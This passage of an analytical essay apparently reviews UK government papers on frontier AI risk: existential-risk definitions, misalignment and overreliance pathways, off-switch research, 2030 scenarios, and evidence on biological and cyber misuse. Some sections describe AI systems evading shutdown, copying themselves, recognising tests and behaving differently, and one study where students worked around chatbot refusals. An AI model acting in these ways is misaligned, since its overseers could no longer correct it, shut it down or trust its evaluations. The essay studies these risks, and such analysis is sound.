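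GO-Science endorsed this claim, but it is weak because people who think the chance of catastrophe is one in a million and people who think it is one in two can both accept the claim. GO-Science based the claim on the "significant uncertainty" in predicting AI, which is as much a reason to doubt a high estimate as a low one.

GO-Science wrote in paragraph 92 that no agreed tests yet existed for the most dangerous characteristics of AI systems. Its failure to rule out existential risk is therefore fairly weak evidence that the risk is high. A patient has more reason to worry when a doctor cannot rule out cancer after a thorough scan than when the doctor has not yet ordered one.

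The claim is still a good reason to develop those tests, which GO-Science said would be helpful. A government would need some idea of the probability before it could justify anything much more expensive.

### How unlikely is "highly unlikely"?

GO-Science wrote in the executive summary that many experts considered an existential threat "highly unlikely". In paragraph 87, it wrote that many experts saw it as a risk with "very low likelihood and few plausible routes to being realised".

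In everyday English these mean much the same. But at the end of the annex GO-Science also printed the full probability yardstick, the fixed scale behind the judgements in Annex B:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

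By this scale, the sceptical experts put the chance of an existential threat at between 10% and 20%. That would make them more worried than Carlsmith was when he first calculated 5%, and at least as worried as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who in his 2020 book *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at about 10%. GO-Science can hardly have meant this, because it contrasted these experts with the people raising the alarm.

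The nearest phrase on the scale to "very low likelihood" is "remote chance", which would make 5% the upper limit. GO-Science probably meant something like this, because it used "very low likelihood" again three months later in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (Annex C, 2024).

Even this reading allows a wide range of probabilities. A government would spend a great deal to avoid a 5% chance of losing its whole population, but very little to avoid a one-in-a-million chance. GO-Science also gave no time period. A 10% chance by 2030 is about 1.5% a year, whereas a 10% chance over a century is about 0.1% a year.

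### Definitions of existential risk

GO-Science noted that definitions of existential risk vary and chose "a risk of human extinction or societal collapse". It did not cite Bostrom or Ord, whose definitions are the best known. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He includes any worthy successors that people might create, so his definition is broader than the word "humanity" suggests.

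The definitions give different answers in several cases:

| Outcome | GO-Science | Bostrom and Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and nothing replaces them | Existential | Existential |
| Society collapses and never recovers | Existential | Existential |
| Society collapses but recovers after 200 years | Existential | Not existential |
| People live in comfort but AI systems rule them for ever | Not existential, unless this counts as collapse | Probably existential |
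| People die out, but AI successors with good lives carry on | Existential | Probably not existential |

GO-Science's definition is easier to use, because a minister can picture a collapse without a theory of what humanity might achieve. It also makes an existential threat harder to rule out, since it includes disasters people would recover from. But it may leave out the outcome in Carlsmith's fifth premise, in which AI systems permanently take power from almost everyone.

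DSIT did not use the word "existential" in the main text of the UK government's discussion paper, though it appears in the titles of two works in the notes, one of them about disinformation. DSIT wrote that many experts feared a loss of control that "could be permanent and catastrophic", which Bostrom and Ord would probably call an existential risk. It gave no reason for leaving this contentious word out of the paper that delegates were most likely to read.

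Whether lost trust in AI, which DSIT called the "overarching risk", counts as existential also depends on the definition. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops the technology it could have had, as an existential catastrophe. If people lost trust in AI and gave it up for ever, the result might qualify. It would not meet GO-Science's definition, because nobody would die and society would carry on.

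DSIT's mention of future generations may simply have been part of the government's message that week, since its announcement of the papers also mentioned AI's "opportunities for future generations". In Annex A, GO-Science put a similar risk last in a list of eight, after loss of control and overreliance.

DSIT's ranking is hard to defend. Distrust is rarely permanent, and several countries that turned against nuclear power have since reconsidered. DSIT said it discussed the other risks to encourage action on them, so that people could enjoy AI's full benefits, but the stronger reason to worry about a catastrophe is that it might kill people.

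### What a model would need to do

In paragraph 88, GO-Science set out two conditions for an existential risk. First, a model must have some control over systems with major effects, such as weapons or finance, whether people give it that control or it gains control itself. Second, it must be able to manipulate those systems and defeat any safeguards. The harm could be indirect, as when an AI system's actions start a war. It could come from a misaligned model that seeks power, or be a side effect of something else.

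DSIT ended its section on loss of control with almost the same condition as GO-Science. Both teams used the phrase "given or gain some control over systems with significant impacts", so one probably copied from the other or they shared a draft. DSIT gave the armed forces and finance as examples of such systems. It applied the condition to a "catastrophic" risk, while GO-Science applied it to an "existential" one.

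The executive summary of Annex A is stricter. GO-Science wrote there that AI systems would have to outpace safeguards, gain control over critical systems and be able to avoid shutdown. It left out the possibility that people might hand over control. Someone who read only the summary would picture an AI system that acts against its operators, which is only one of the dangers GO-Science described later.

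Both versions also fit misuse badly, though the summary lists misuse as a possible cause of an existential threat. If a terrorist used a chatbot's advice to make a deadly virus, the chatbot would not need control over anything.

### Three pathways to catastrophe

GO-Science then listed three ways in which AI could cause a catastrophic or existential outcome:

- Misalignment: a self-improving system that can act in the physical world without supervision pursues its goal in a way that harms people. It must also be able to avoid correction or shutdown.
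- Single point of failure: competition gives one company a technical lead. Its model comes to control several key systems, or becomes the basis for other models that do. These systems then fail in unexpected ways because of poor safety, weak control and misuse.
- Overreliance: as AI improves, people give it more control over critical systems, until they depend irreversibly on something they do not fully understand. They cannot contain the failures that follow.

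In this part of the web version, the note numbers in the text are one higher than the matching numbers in the reference list, so a reader who follows them literally will find a paper on machine translation cited for the claim about shutting AI down. With the numbers corrected, GO-Science cited three sources for the pathways: a 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, a 2022 paper by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, and a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong by Karl von Wendt and colleagues. It cited all three together, without saying which pathway came from which source.

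Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit that organised the 2023 statement on extinction. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, he and his colleagues sorted the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, accidents within organisations, and rogue AI systems. GO-Science's misalignment pathway closely matches their account of rogue AI. Its overreliance pathway resembles part of their account of the AI race, in which competition pushes companies to automate more and more until people can no longer manage without AI. GO-Science did not treat malicious use or organisational accidents as separate pathways.

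The single point of failure does not closely match any of those four categories. GO-Science may have taken it from the experts it consulted or from the LessWrong post *Paths to failure*, which came out of a project to write realistic stories about uncontrollable AI.

This pathway does not require an AI system with bad intentions, and ordinary software has already failed in a similar way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and British doctors lost access to patients' records, but engineers repaired most of the damage within days. To meet GO-Science's definition of existential, a failure would have to last long enough for society to collapse, and GO-Science did not explain why people could not recover first.

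Overreliance is a partial answer, because people who had lost the skills to run a power grid could not easily take over from a failing AI system. DSIT's argument about gradually handing decisions to AI is very similar. The main difference is that it ends with AI systems steering society against its long-term interests, while GO-Science's ends with a failure that nobody can control.

GO-Science made less use of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen. They argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI can make an existential catastrophe more likely without becoming much more capable or escaping human control. Existing systems can shift power between governments, companies and citizens, and can damage the information people rely on. These effects could make it harder to prevent a nuclear war or respond to a pandemic.

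GO-Science's remark about conflict comes close to this idea, but none of its three pathways includes it. The omission matters because the idea links present harms to existential risk, and elsewhere in the annex GO-Science treated the two as competing for attention.

### Five worrying capabilities

The experts GO-Science consulted named five capabilities that could make an existential risk more likely:

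- Acting independently over many steps.
- Evading shutdown or oversight, for instance by copying itself to other computers.
- Cooperating with other highly capable AI systems.
- Situational awareness, such as recognising a test and behaving differently during it.
- Improving itself.

GO-Science reported some agreement among experts that these were the riskiest characteristics, but none on whether or when they would appear. The experts also disagreed about whether developers would have to build such abilities deliberately or whether the abilities could emerge in training. This matters for legislation because a government can forbid companies to build a self-copying system, but a ban is less useful against an ability that emerges without anyone intending or noticing it.

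GO-Science's definition of misalignment causes a problem here because it covers any system that "has the capability to pursue an objective in unintended ways", outside its developers' limits and society's moral norms. Read literally, this makes a system misaligned if it could behave this way, even if it never does. Most researchers use the word to describe a system's goals and treat capability separately, as DSIT did in its section on loss of control.

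### Switching an AI system off

GO-Science listed several technical safeguards. Developers could make a model's decisions easier to inspect, test how well it follows human values, limit the tools it can use, and install tripwires that shut it down if it misbehaves. They could also try to design systems that do not resist shutdown. GO-Science warned that experts disagreed about whether these measures would work. It also listed non-technical measures, such as requiring companies to report the training of very large models.

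The annex cited two 2016 papers on shutdown. One, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, was by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, who also worked on the Oxford race model. They studied how to prevent systems that learn from rewards by trial and error from learning to avoid interruption.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for fetching boxes from outside and 6 for sorting boxes indoors, so it should fetch. But it rains half the time, and whenever it does, a worker switches the robot off and carries it in before it can finish. Fetching then earns only 5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. A more capable robot might instead learn to avoid the worker.

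Orseau and Armstrong proposed making the system learn as if nobody would interrupt it again. They showed that one common method, Q-learning, already does this, because it scores each choice by the best action that could follow. A related method, Sarsa, needs a small change because it scores a choice by the action that did follow, even if a person forced that action on the system. The result is useful for systems that learn from rewards, but it offers less protection against an agent that can work out what it would lose by shutting down.

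In *The Off-Switch Game*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley studied that harder case by asking when a system that reasons about its choices would let a person switch it off.

Imagine an AI assistant that is thinking of rebooking its user's flight. It wants whatever the user wants, but it isn't sure what that is. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the change would be worth 10 points to the user and a 40% chance that it would cost the user 10. The assistant has three options:

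- Rebook at once. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switch itself off. The value is 0.
- Propose the change and let the user switch it off if the idea is bad. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The assistant does best by leaving the decision to the user, because the user knows something it doesn't. It has no rule telling it to obey. It accepts the off switch because it is uncertain, and that reason weakens as it becomes more confident or as the user makes more mistakes:

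| Assistant's confidence that the change is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a user who never errs | User error rate at which waiting stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

If the stakes are equal on each side, the assistant should defer only if the user is less likely to be wrong than it is. An assistant that is 99% confident would ignore a user who makes the wrong choice 2% of the time. This would be reasonable if its confidence were justified, but if it had learned the user's preferences incorrectly, the off switch would fail when the user needed it.

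The game also assumes that the system has the same goal as the person. An agent with a different goal would gain nothing from the person's judgement, and Bostrom's argument about self-preservation would apply to it. The paper therefore shows that a rational system can allow itself to be shut down, but only if its developers have already solved much of the alignment problem. GO-Science wrote that the debate depends partly on whether models would develop a goal of avoiding shutdown, and it was right to treat that question as open.

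A working off switch would not solve overreliance either, because people might not dare to turn off a system that hospitals and power stations depended on.

### The five scenarios for 2030

GO-Science explored this problem in its scenarios. It grouped 27 uncertainties about the future of AI into five: capability, access, safety, use and international cooperation. It then imagined two extreme outcomes for each of the five, which gave 32 combinations. After removing those that seemed implausible or incoherent, it had 13. Experts voted on these, and GO-Science chose five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting".

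This method produces a good range of situations for testing policies, but it does not select the most likely ones. GO-Science also left out new government action, so that officials could try their own ideas in each scenario, and excluded mostly benign futures. The five troubling scenarios are therefore not evidence that serious problems are certain.

GO-Science scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A high score for access means that powerful AI is widely available:

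| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unpredictable advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2. AI disrupts the workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3. AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4. Advanced AI on a knife edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 5. AI disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

In the scenario "Unpredictable advanced AI", open-source developers combine existing tools into powerful agents that anyone can use. The agents hijack other people's computers to finish their tasks, and terrorists try to develop biological weapons with them. Academics also use them to discover vaccines.

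"AI disrupts the workforce" is about systems that work as intended. Large companies use them to replace staff in IT, accounting and transport, and the public protests about unemployment and poverty. People worry less about existential risk than they did in the early 2020s.

In the "Wild West" scenario, many companies and countries sell moderately capable AI. Criminals use it for fraud and voice cloning on a scale that overwhelms the police. In the "AI disappoints" scenario, models still make too many mistakes, and investors move on to fusion energy and quantum computing.

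### Advanced AI on a knife edge

The fourth scenario is closest to the existential-risk literature. Shortly before 2030, a large technology company launches a system it calls artificial general intelligence, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system can work on one task for days or weeks, set its own intermediate goals and control robots. Only paying customers can use it, and the company keeps its design secret while hackers try to steal it.

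Life has mostly improved. AI has helped solve major health problems, some employers have shortened the working week, and most people are happy to use AI assistants. But the company's safety tests can no longer cover everything the system might do. Evaluators cannot tell whether it is behaving well or has recognised that they are testing it. They also worry that it could get round its safeguards and improve its own code, which some researchers think could lead to an uncontrollable superintelligence.

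GO-Science described the danger of self-improvement more definitely in the longer version. In October 2023 it wrote that "cautious testing" suggested the system might be able to improve itself. In the longer version it wrote that there was "convincing evidence" that the system might be capable of *rapid* self-improvement, although existing safety mechanisms had so far managed this.

The scenario combines all three of the annex's pathways. The system may be misaligned, one company controls it, and society depends on it too much to pause it easily. GO-Science concluded that policymakers should make sure developers design ways to recall and contain such a system well before anyone needs them. It also wrote that this scenario had the greatest potential for both benefit and catastrophe. Some experts thought a catastrophe by 2030 was implausible, while others thought the scenario plausible enough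 to plan for.

The knife-edge world's safety score of 4 out of 5 is therefore surprising. The score seems to measure how good the safeguards are in general, not whether they are good enough for this system. An official who compared only the scores would think this world much safer than the "Wild West", which scores 2, even though the knife-edge world's worst outcome is far worse.

None of the five scenarios includes an existential catastrophe. GO-Science placed superintelligence among its "wildcards", which it considered possible but unlikely by 2030. It suggested that policymakers use the wildcards as shocks to test their plans.

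### Elements that had appeared by late 2026

GO-Science expected the real future to mix elements of all five scenarios, and by late 2026 several of those elements had appeared. The UK AI Security Institute has encountered the evaluators' problem from the knife-edge scenario in practice with newer Claude models. Leading models complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time, which is still short of the days or weeks in the scenario, and people remain closely involved in AI research. Amodei called for a slowdown before anyone had built the system the scenario describes.

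The agents in Scenario 1, which cause damage while pursuing a task, resemble the Claude models that broke into real computer systems, but they come from open-source developers with few safeguards rather than from a leading company. The "AI disappoints" scenario describes systems that struggle with tasks that have many steps. That description no longer fits the best models, though Epoch AI found that those models could not yet take over its researchers' jobs.

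### Present harms and unpredictable risks

GO-Science did not want existential risk to dominate policy. In paragraph 82 of the annex, it argued that future risks would include worse versions of today's risks, so work on current harms would probably prepare for "some" of them. It said that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear, near-term ones "would be inefficient".

There is a good case for focusing on current harms, because people can check the results. Nobody can be as sure that a safeguard would work against a system that does not exist. A regulator that learns to investigate biased hiring software also learns how to inspect a model and make a company fix it. Bender and Hanna, whom GO-Science cited in paragraph 87, had made a similar complaint about priorities.

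Whether a focus on existential risk is inefficient depends on the probabilities that GO-Science left vague. Suppose the chance of human extinction from AI is 1%, and a research programme would reduce that risk by a hundredth. In a country of 68 million people, the programme would save 6,800 lives on average (68 million × 0.01 × 0.01), not counting people abroad or future generations. If the chance is one in a million, the same programme would save less than one life on average. A sceptic can fairly reply that nobody knows whether a programme would reduce the risk by a hundredth or not at all.

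GO-Science's argument is also weakest for the risks it considered most serious. People usually improve safeguards by learning from failures, which they must first notice and survive. Testers would miss the faults of a model that behaved well only during tests, and a society that depended irreversibly on AI could not easily recover from a failure. GO-Science itself warned in paragraph 38 that safeguards could fall behind if dangerous capabilities developed quickly or unexpectedly.

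There is little historical evidence that existential risk had always crowded out other concerns in Britain. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace British concern about catastrophic AI risk to around 2012, but note that regulatory discussion at the time focused on bias. The balance had shifted by the Bletchley summit, and paragraph 82 was a reasonable warning about that shift. It was a weaker argument against preparing for catastrophe, because a government can pay to address both catastrophic and other risks, using some of the same inspectors, tests and reporting rules.

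## Misuse and present-day harms

In the UK government's discussion paper, DSIT gave far more space to misuse and societal harms (96 notes) than to loss of control (32 notes). These passages show how the government wrote about AI when it was not discussing human extinction.

Security analysts usually start with the people who might do harm, asking what they want, what they can already do and which obstacles a new technology would remove. Researchers who study existential risk more often start with the worst outcome and work back to the conditions that would allow it. Even when they use the same sources, the two approaches can lead a government to worry about different things.

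### Language models and biological design tools

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguished two kinds of AI system that could help someone misuse biology. Jonas Sandbrink was a doctoral researcher in medicine at Oxford, funded by Open Philanthropy. He argued that large language models mainly lower barriers, because they can explain a subject to a beginner, help with planning and suggest why an experiment went wrong. More people could then do what only specialists can do now.

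Biological design tools are AI systems that learn from biological data and help scientists design proteins or other biological agents. Sandbrink expected these tools to increase the maximum possible harm, because a skilled user might create something worse than any natural disease. This effect would multiply any increase in attacks caused by language models. If language models doubled the number of successful attacks and design tools made each one ten times as deadly, expected deaths would rise twentyfold.

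Sandbrink was less sure how far a chatbot could replace tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down. He thought it would help little with physical skills, such as handling a pipette, but might help more with techniques that an expert could put into words or knowledge scattered across several fields. He called the risks "still largely speculative" and asked for studies that compared AI with ordinary internet use.

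DSIT's definition of a biological design tool follows Sandbrink's almost word for word, and DSIT cited him only for that definition. It repeated his point that language models could make specialised tools easier to use, but left out his worst case, "pathogens capable of posing an existential threat". DSIT did not mention pandemics in its passage on biological and chemical weapons.

### The evidence on biology in 2023

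One of DSIT's sources, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training had one hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. They could choose which chatbots to use, including GPT-4. The chatbots named four viruses that might cause a pandemic and gave general guidance on how someone might obtain them. Two groups had to work around occasional refusals, and the third met none.

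Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make such viruses "widely accessible" as soon as scientists had credibly identified them. The exercise cannot support a claim that strong. No group attempted the task with a search engine alone, the students could also search the web on their own devices, and nobody did laboratory work. The students had already heard experts speak about deliberate pandemics. The researchers described the exercise as qualitative and not rigorous, and they accepted that chatbots could not yet show a non-expert how to reliably cause a pandemic.

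According to DSIT, "studies have shown" that AI systems may explain how to acquire "biological and chemical materials". Its note for this sentence cites only the classroom exercise, which was about viruses.

DSIT relied most heavily on *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, a report that was not yet public. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. DSIT listed the report as "forthcoming" in six of the 16 notes on this subject, and in five of those it cited nothing else. It used the report to support claims about both the risk and its limits, including that models can give tailored scientific instructions and that "significant barriers" remain to new laboratory work.

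NTI released the report in London alongside the summit, according to NTI's *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies*, so readers could not check these claims when DSIT published its paper. The report's executive summary says its findings draw on interviews, which can show what experts think but do not measure what AI can do. DSIT accurately reported one of NTI's findings, that experts disagreed about the level of risk.

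DSIT also acknowledged that it "remains unclear" whether frontier AI adds anything to existing tools such as web search, "as studies do not yet control for this". Sandbrink had made the same criticism of the classroom exercise. DSIT's caveat is the most important sentence in its passage on biology, because there is no reason to restrict a chatbot for giving information that anyone can find with a search engine. It appears at the end of a paragraph about future capabilities, where a reader could easily miss it.

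### Controlled studies since 2023

Researchers call the extra ability AI gives a person, compared with other available tools, "uplift". To measure it, they give one group AI and the internet and another group the internet alone. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran such a test with models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference in the quality of the groups' attack plans.

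Later studies found large gains on written and computer-based work:

- In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol. That does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, these odds would mean that 54% of the AI group did.
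- Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, run at Amazon. People with a little scientific education planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper, some of them using AI, and experts scored the plans without knowing which people had used it. The researchers confirmed a material benefit from AI only for radiological attacks. Help with one step in biology may therefore not improve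 a whole plan, which also depends on the steps where AI helps least.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI for eight weeks on laboratory tasks that together modelled the making of a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. People with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps, but both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

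The trial had only nine successes in total, so its results were compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though this estimate was also compatible with no benefit.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans read the participants' conversations with the models and attributed much of the participants' trouble to bad advice. Many readers had taken the trial as proof that tacit knowledge protects against misuse. For one task, the original analysis implied that 56 people with AI had chosen suitable materials and that most of them then failed at the bench. According to the laboratory notebooks, only 29 had used an approach that could have worked,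 and 12 of those succeeded, so the success rate for the practical step was as high as 41%, not 21%. The researchers also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes in the earlier models' advice.

DSIT was right to call AI's effect on biological risk "still limited" in 2023. The later studies support its expectation that the barriers would fall, but they have not shown that AI lets a novice make a biological weapon.

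They also tested only novices. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose work with its models could support weapons development. Trained scientists need less help in the laboratory, so Sandbrink's concern about the ceiling of harm matters more for them than his concern about barriers. Design tools are also spreading. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

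### Cyberattacks in the discussion paper

DSIT was more confident about cyberattacks. It wrote that frontier AI was "likely to significantly exacerbate existing cyber risks" by helping beginners, saving experts time and making fraudulent messages more convincing. It judged that models in 2023 offered limited help because their answers were often wrong or useless.

Some of DSIT's evidence was weaker than its wording suggested. DSIT wrote that AI was "saving skilled threat actors time" and gave the example of viruses that change to avoid detection. But the sources in note 212 are demonstrations by security companies, which show what criminals could do rather than what they were doing. As evidence of new attack techniques, DSIT cited DeepLocker, a 2018 demonstration by IBM researchers that predated the wide use of large language models. DSIT had more relevant evidence from underground forums,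 where users claimed to be recreating malware with ChatGPT.

DSIT left open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. It suggested defenders might fall behind at first, because finding and fixing software flaws could require much more capable AI than existed in 2023.

### Annex B's forecasts

Annex B and the discussion paper both contain the phrase "faster paced, more effective and larger scale cyber intrusion", and DSIT cited Annex B when it claimed that AI would "almost certainly" lower the barriers for less skilled attackers. Only Annex B ranks the risks. In it, the UK government expected digital risks, such as hacking, fraud and child sexual abuse images, to be the most likely and to have the greatest impact to 2025. It expected political risks, such as disinformation, to become as significant by then, and physical risks to rise as companies built AI into infrastructure.

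Annex B contains no references and no data on attacks. Its charts cover the growth of AI, showing how quickly apps reached 100 million users, who builds notable AI systems, and how much computing power developers use to train them.

Several of the forecasts are precise enough to check, using the probability scale printed in the annex:

| Forecast to 2025 | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Developers release larger, better language models | 95–100% | Happened |
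| AI progress slows | 25–35% | Did not happen |
| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones | 10–20% | Did not happen, though the gap narrowed to between four and eight months |
| Generative AI fully automates hacking | 25–35% | Did not happen |
| Threats emerge that nobody anticipated | 95–100% | Hard to judge, because the government did not list every threat it had anticipated |

This is a good record, but only weak evidence that the probabilities were right. If the three less likely events were independent and the government's figures were correct, the chance that none would happen was about 42% (0.7 × 0.85 × 0.7). Other forecasts are too vague to score. For instance, the government said criminals would be "less likely" to create new kinds of malware, but not less likely than what.

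The forecast that hacking was unlikely to be fully automated came closest to failing. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the best models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. By then, one model had also completed tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. This is still well short of full automation, though "unlikely" on the government's scale allowed about a one-in-three chance of it.

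Annex B's short horizon caused a larger problem. The government assessed only about the next 18 months, to spring 2025, and wrote that experiments in using AI to find software flaws were "significantly less mature" than the use of AI in phishing. By 2026 flaws found with AI had become an urgent problem. That October, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Attackers soon broke into a researcher's decoy servers, although by 26 October SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation.

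The PHP case supports DSIT's uncertainty about whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Defenders found the flaws first, and AI had made their search faster, but it did less to speed up the repairs. They then had to update a huge number of websites before attackers could use the same information.

The ranking of digital risks above physical ones has held up so far. The public evidence on biological weapons still consists mostly of experiments and blocked accounts, while AI models have now broken into real computer systems, including systems that Claude entered during security tests.

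### Security analysis with some borrowed sources

The misuse passages mostly follow conventional security analysis. DSIT and the government asked who might attack, what obstacles they would face and how much AI would help. In Annex B, the government wrote that terrorists would "almost certainly" still depend on physical supply chains for sophisticated attacks, and would need equipment and tacit knowledge. Historians of failed weapons programmes emphasise the same obstacles, and Sandbrink took much of his account of them from those historians' work.

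Researchers who worry about global catastrophe wrote several of the sources on biology. Soice and colleagues warned that the number of people able to kill tens of millions could increase dramatically. DSIT used their evidence about access to information but did not repeat the warning, and its security reasoning does not depend on the idea of existential risk.

DSIT came closer to existential-risk reasoning in two places. In the passage on cyberattacks, it called autonomous replication a particular concern and cited the ARC Evals tests. In the passage on disinformation, it drew on a survey of AI deception co-written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and suggested that AI systems might learn from millions of conversations and become better than people at manipulation. Both dangers come partly from what an AI system could do without a person directing it, which connects these passages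 to DSIT's section on loss of control.

DSIT made its passage on biology easier to defend by leaving out the worst cases, but this also hid a reason for acting early. An attack that could kill millions may justify precautions even if it is much less likely than fraud. DSIT could have said so without claiming that anyone was close to carrying out such an attack.

### Sources on societal harms

DSIT discussed three societal harms in detail, citing mostly sources from outside the existential-risk groups. On jobs, it cited David Autor three times and also cited Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who study how automation removes some tasks and creates others. DSIT concluded that the effects were uncertain and that new roles might roughly offset the lost ones, as they had before 1980.

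On bias, DSIT's paper cited regulators, DeepMind researchers and Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who studies the data used to train AI. The whole section opened with a 2023 paper by Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, who also sat on the review panel. DSIT misdated that paper to 2019 and elsewhere credited one of Solaiman's earlier papers to a co-author, Amanda Askell.

DSIT cited research by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which found that 30% of adults online were unsure whether information was true or did not consider the question. DSIT warned that people might stop trusting accurate information as well as false. AI answers in search engines could also take readers away from the news organisations that correct false stories.

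Surprisingly, DSIT did not cite *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), probably the best-known paper on the harms of large language models. Emily Bender, who co-wrote it, appears in the notes only as a sceptic about loss of control, so a reader would not learn that she had helped to identify several other risks.

The two groups of authors overlap. Anton Korinek, who worked with GovAI, wrote a source on unemployment with Joseph Stiglitz. Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk co-wrote one on misinformation and another that DSIT cited on bias. The section on loss of control cites Acemoglu's *Harms of AI* to support the claim that companies will have growing incentives to use AI. The passages therefore differ more in their arguments than in their authors' fields.

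### Discrimination as an alignment problem

At the end of its passage on bias, DSIT wrote that discrimination "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", because systems that discriminate behave in ways their developers did not intend. It said this showed that it was important to invest in research on both alignment and ethics.

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find the sickest patients but trained it to predict medical costs. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. This is a small example of Christiano's worry that AI systems will pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people actually want.

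The remedies can overlap too. Developers use human feedback both to reduce a model's bias and to make it follow instructions. DSIT also cited Anthropic research on models that correct their own biased answers when asked. A common framework might also encourage cooperation between two groups of researchers who often compete for attention.

The description fits badly when a system does exactly what its owner wants. A landlord could instruct an AI system to reject certain tenants, and it would discriminate by following the instruction. Many companies do not intend to discriminate but accept the result because it is profitable. Under British law, a rule that puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage can be unlawful whatever its author intended. DSIT's test of developers' intentions is therefore narrower than the legal one.

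Developers may also have to choose between different kinds of fairness. Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay. If the bank could predict repayment perfectly and lent only to people who would repay, it would approve 60 and 30. If it approved 45 from each group, it would refuse 15 people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to 15 in the second who would not. Better alignment research could help the bank carry out either policy, but people would still have to decide which one is fair, and the applicants may disagree with the bank.

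DSIT partly recognised this when it wrote elsewhere that differences in people's values would remain a challenge even after a technical solution. Its passage on bias also focuses on training data, but it cites a paper by Sara Hooker of the review panel, *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*. The paper argues that developers' choices about a model's design can make bias worse, which puts more of the responsibility on the developers.

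Evidence of bias is also of little use in predicting whether AI systems will seek power. The hospital algorithm was not trying to stay in use, and its developers could correct it once someone had found the error. It was harder to get access to the data, show who had lost out and persuade the company to change its product. Audits, legal rights and independent regulators help with those tasks at least as much as alignment research does.

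## Safety processes for AI companies

The discussion paper and its annexes describe what could go wrong with AI, and DSIT's processes paper covers what the companies that build frontier models could do about it. DSIT offered them "a potential menu" of safety measures without "suggesting or mandating any particular combination". The most demanding measure is for a company to decide in advance how dangerous a model may become before work on it stops. Researchers worried about an AI catastrophe had published that idea a month earlier, but DSIT described it in language a bank might use about its own risks.

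### The nine processes

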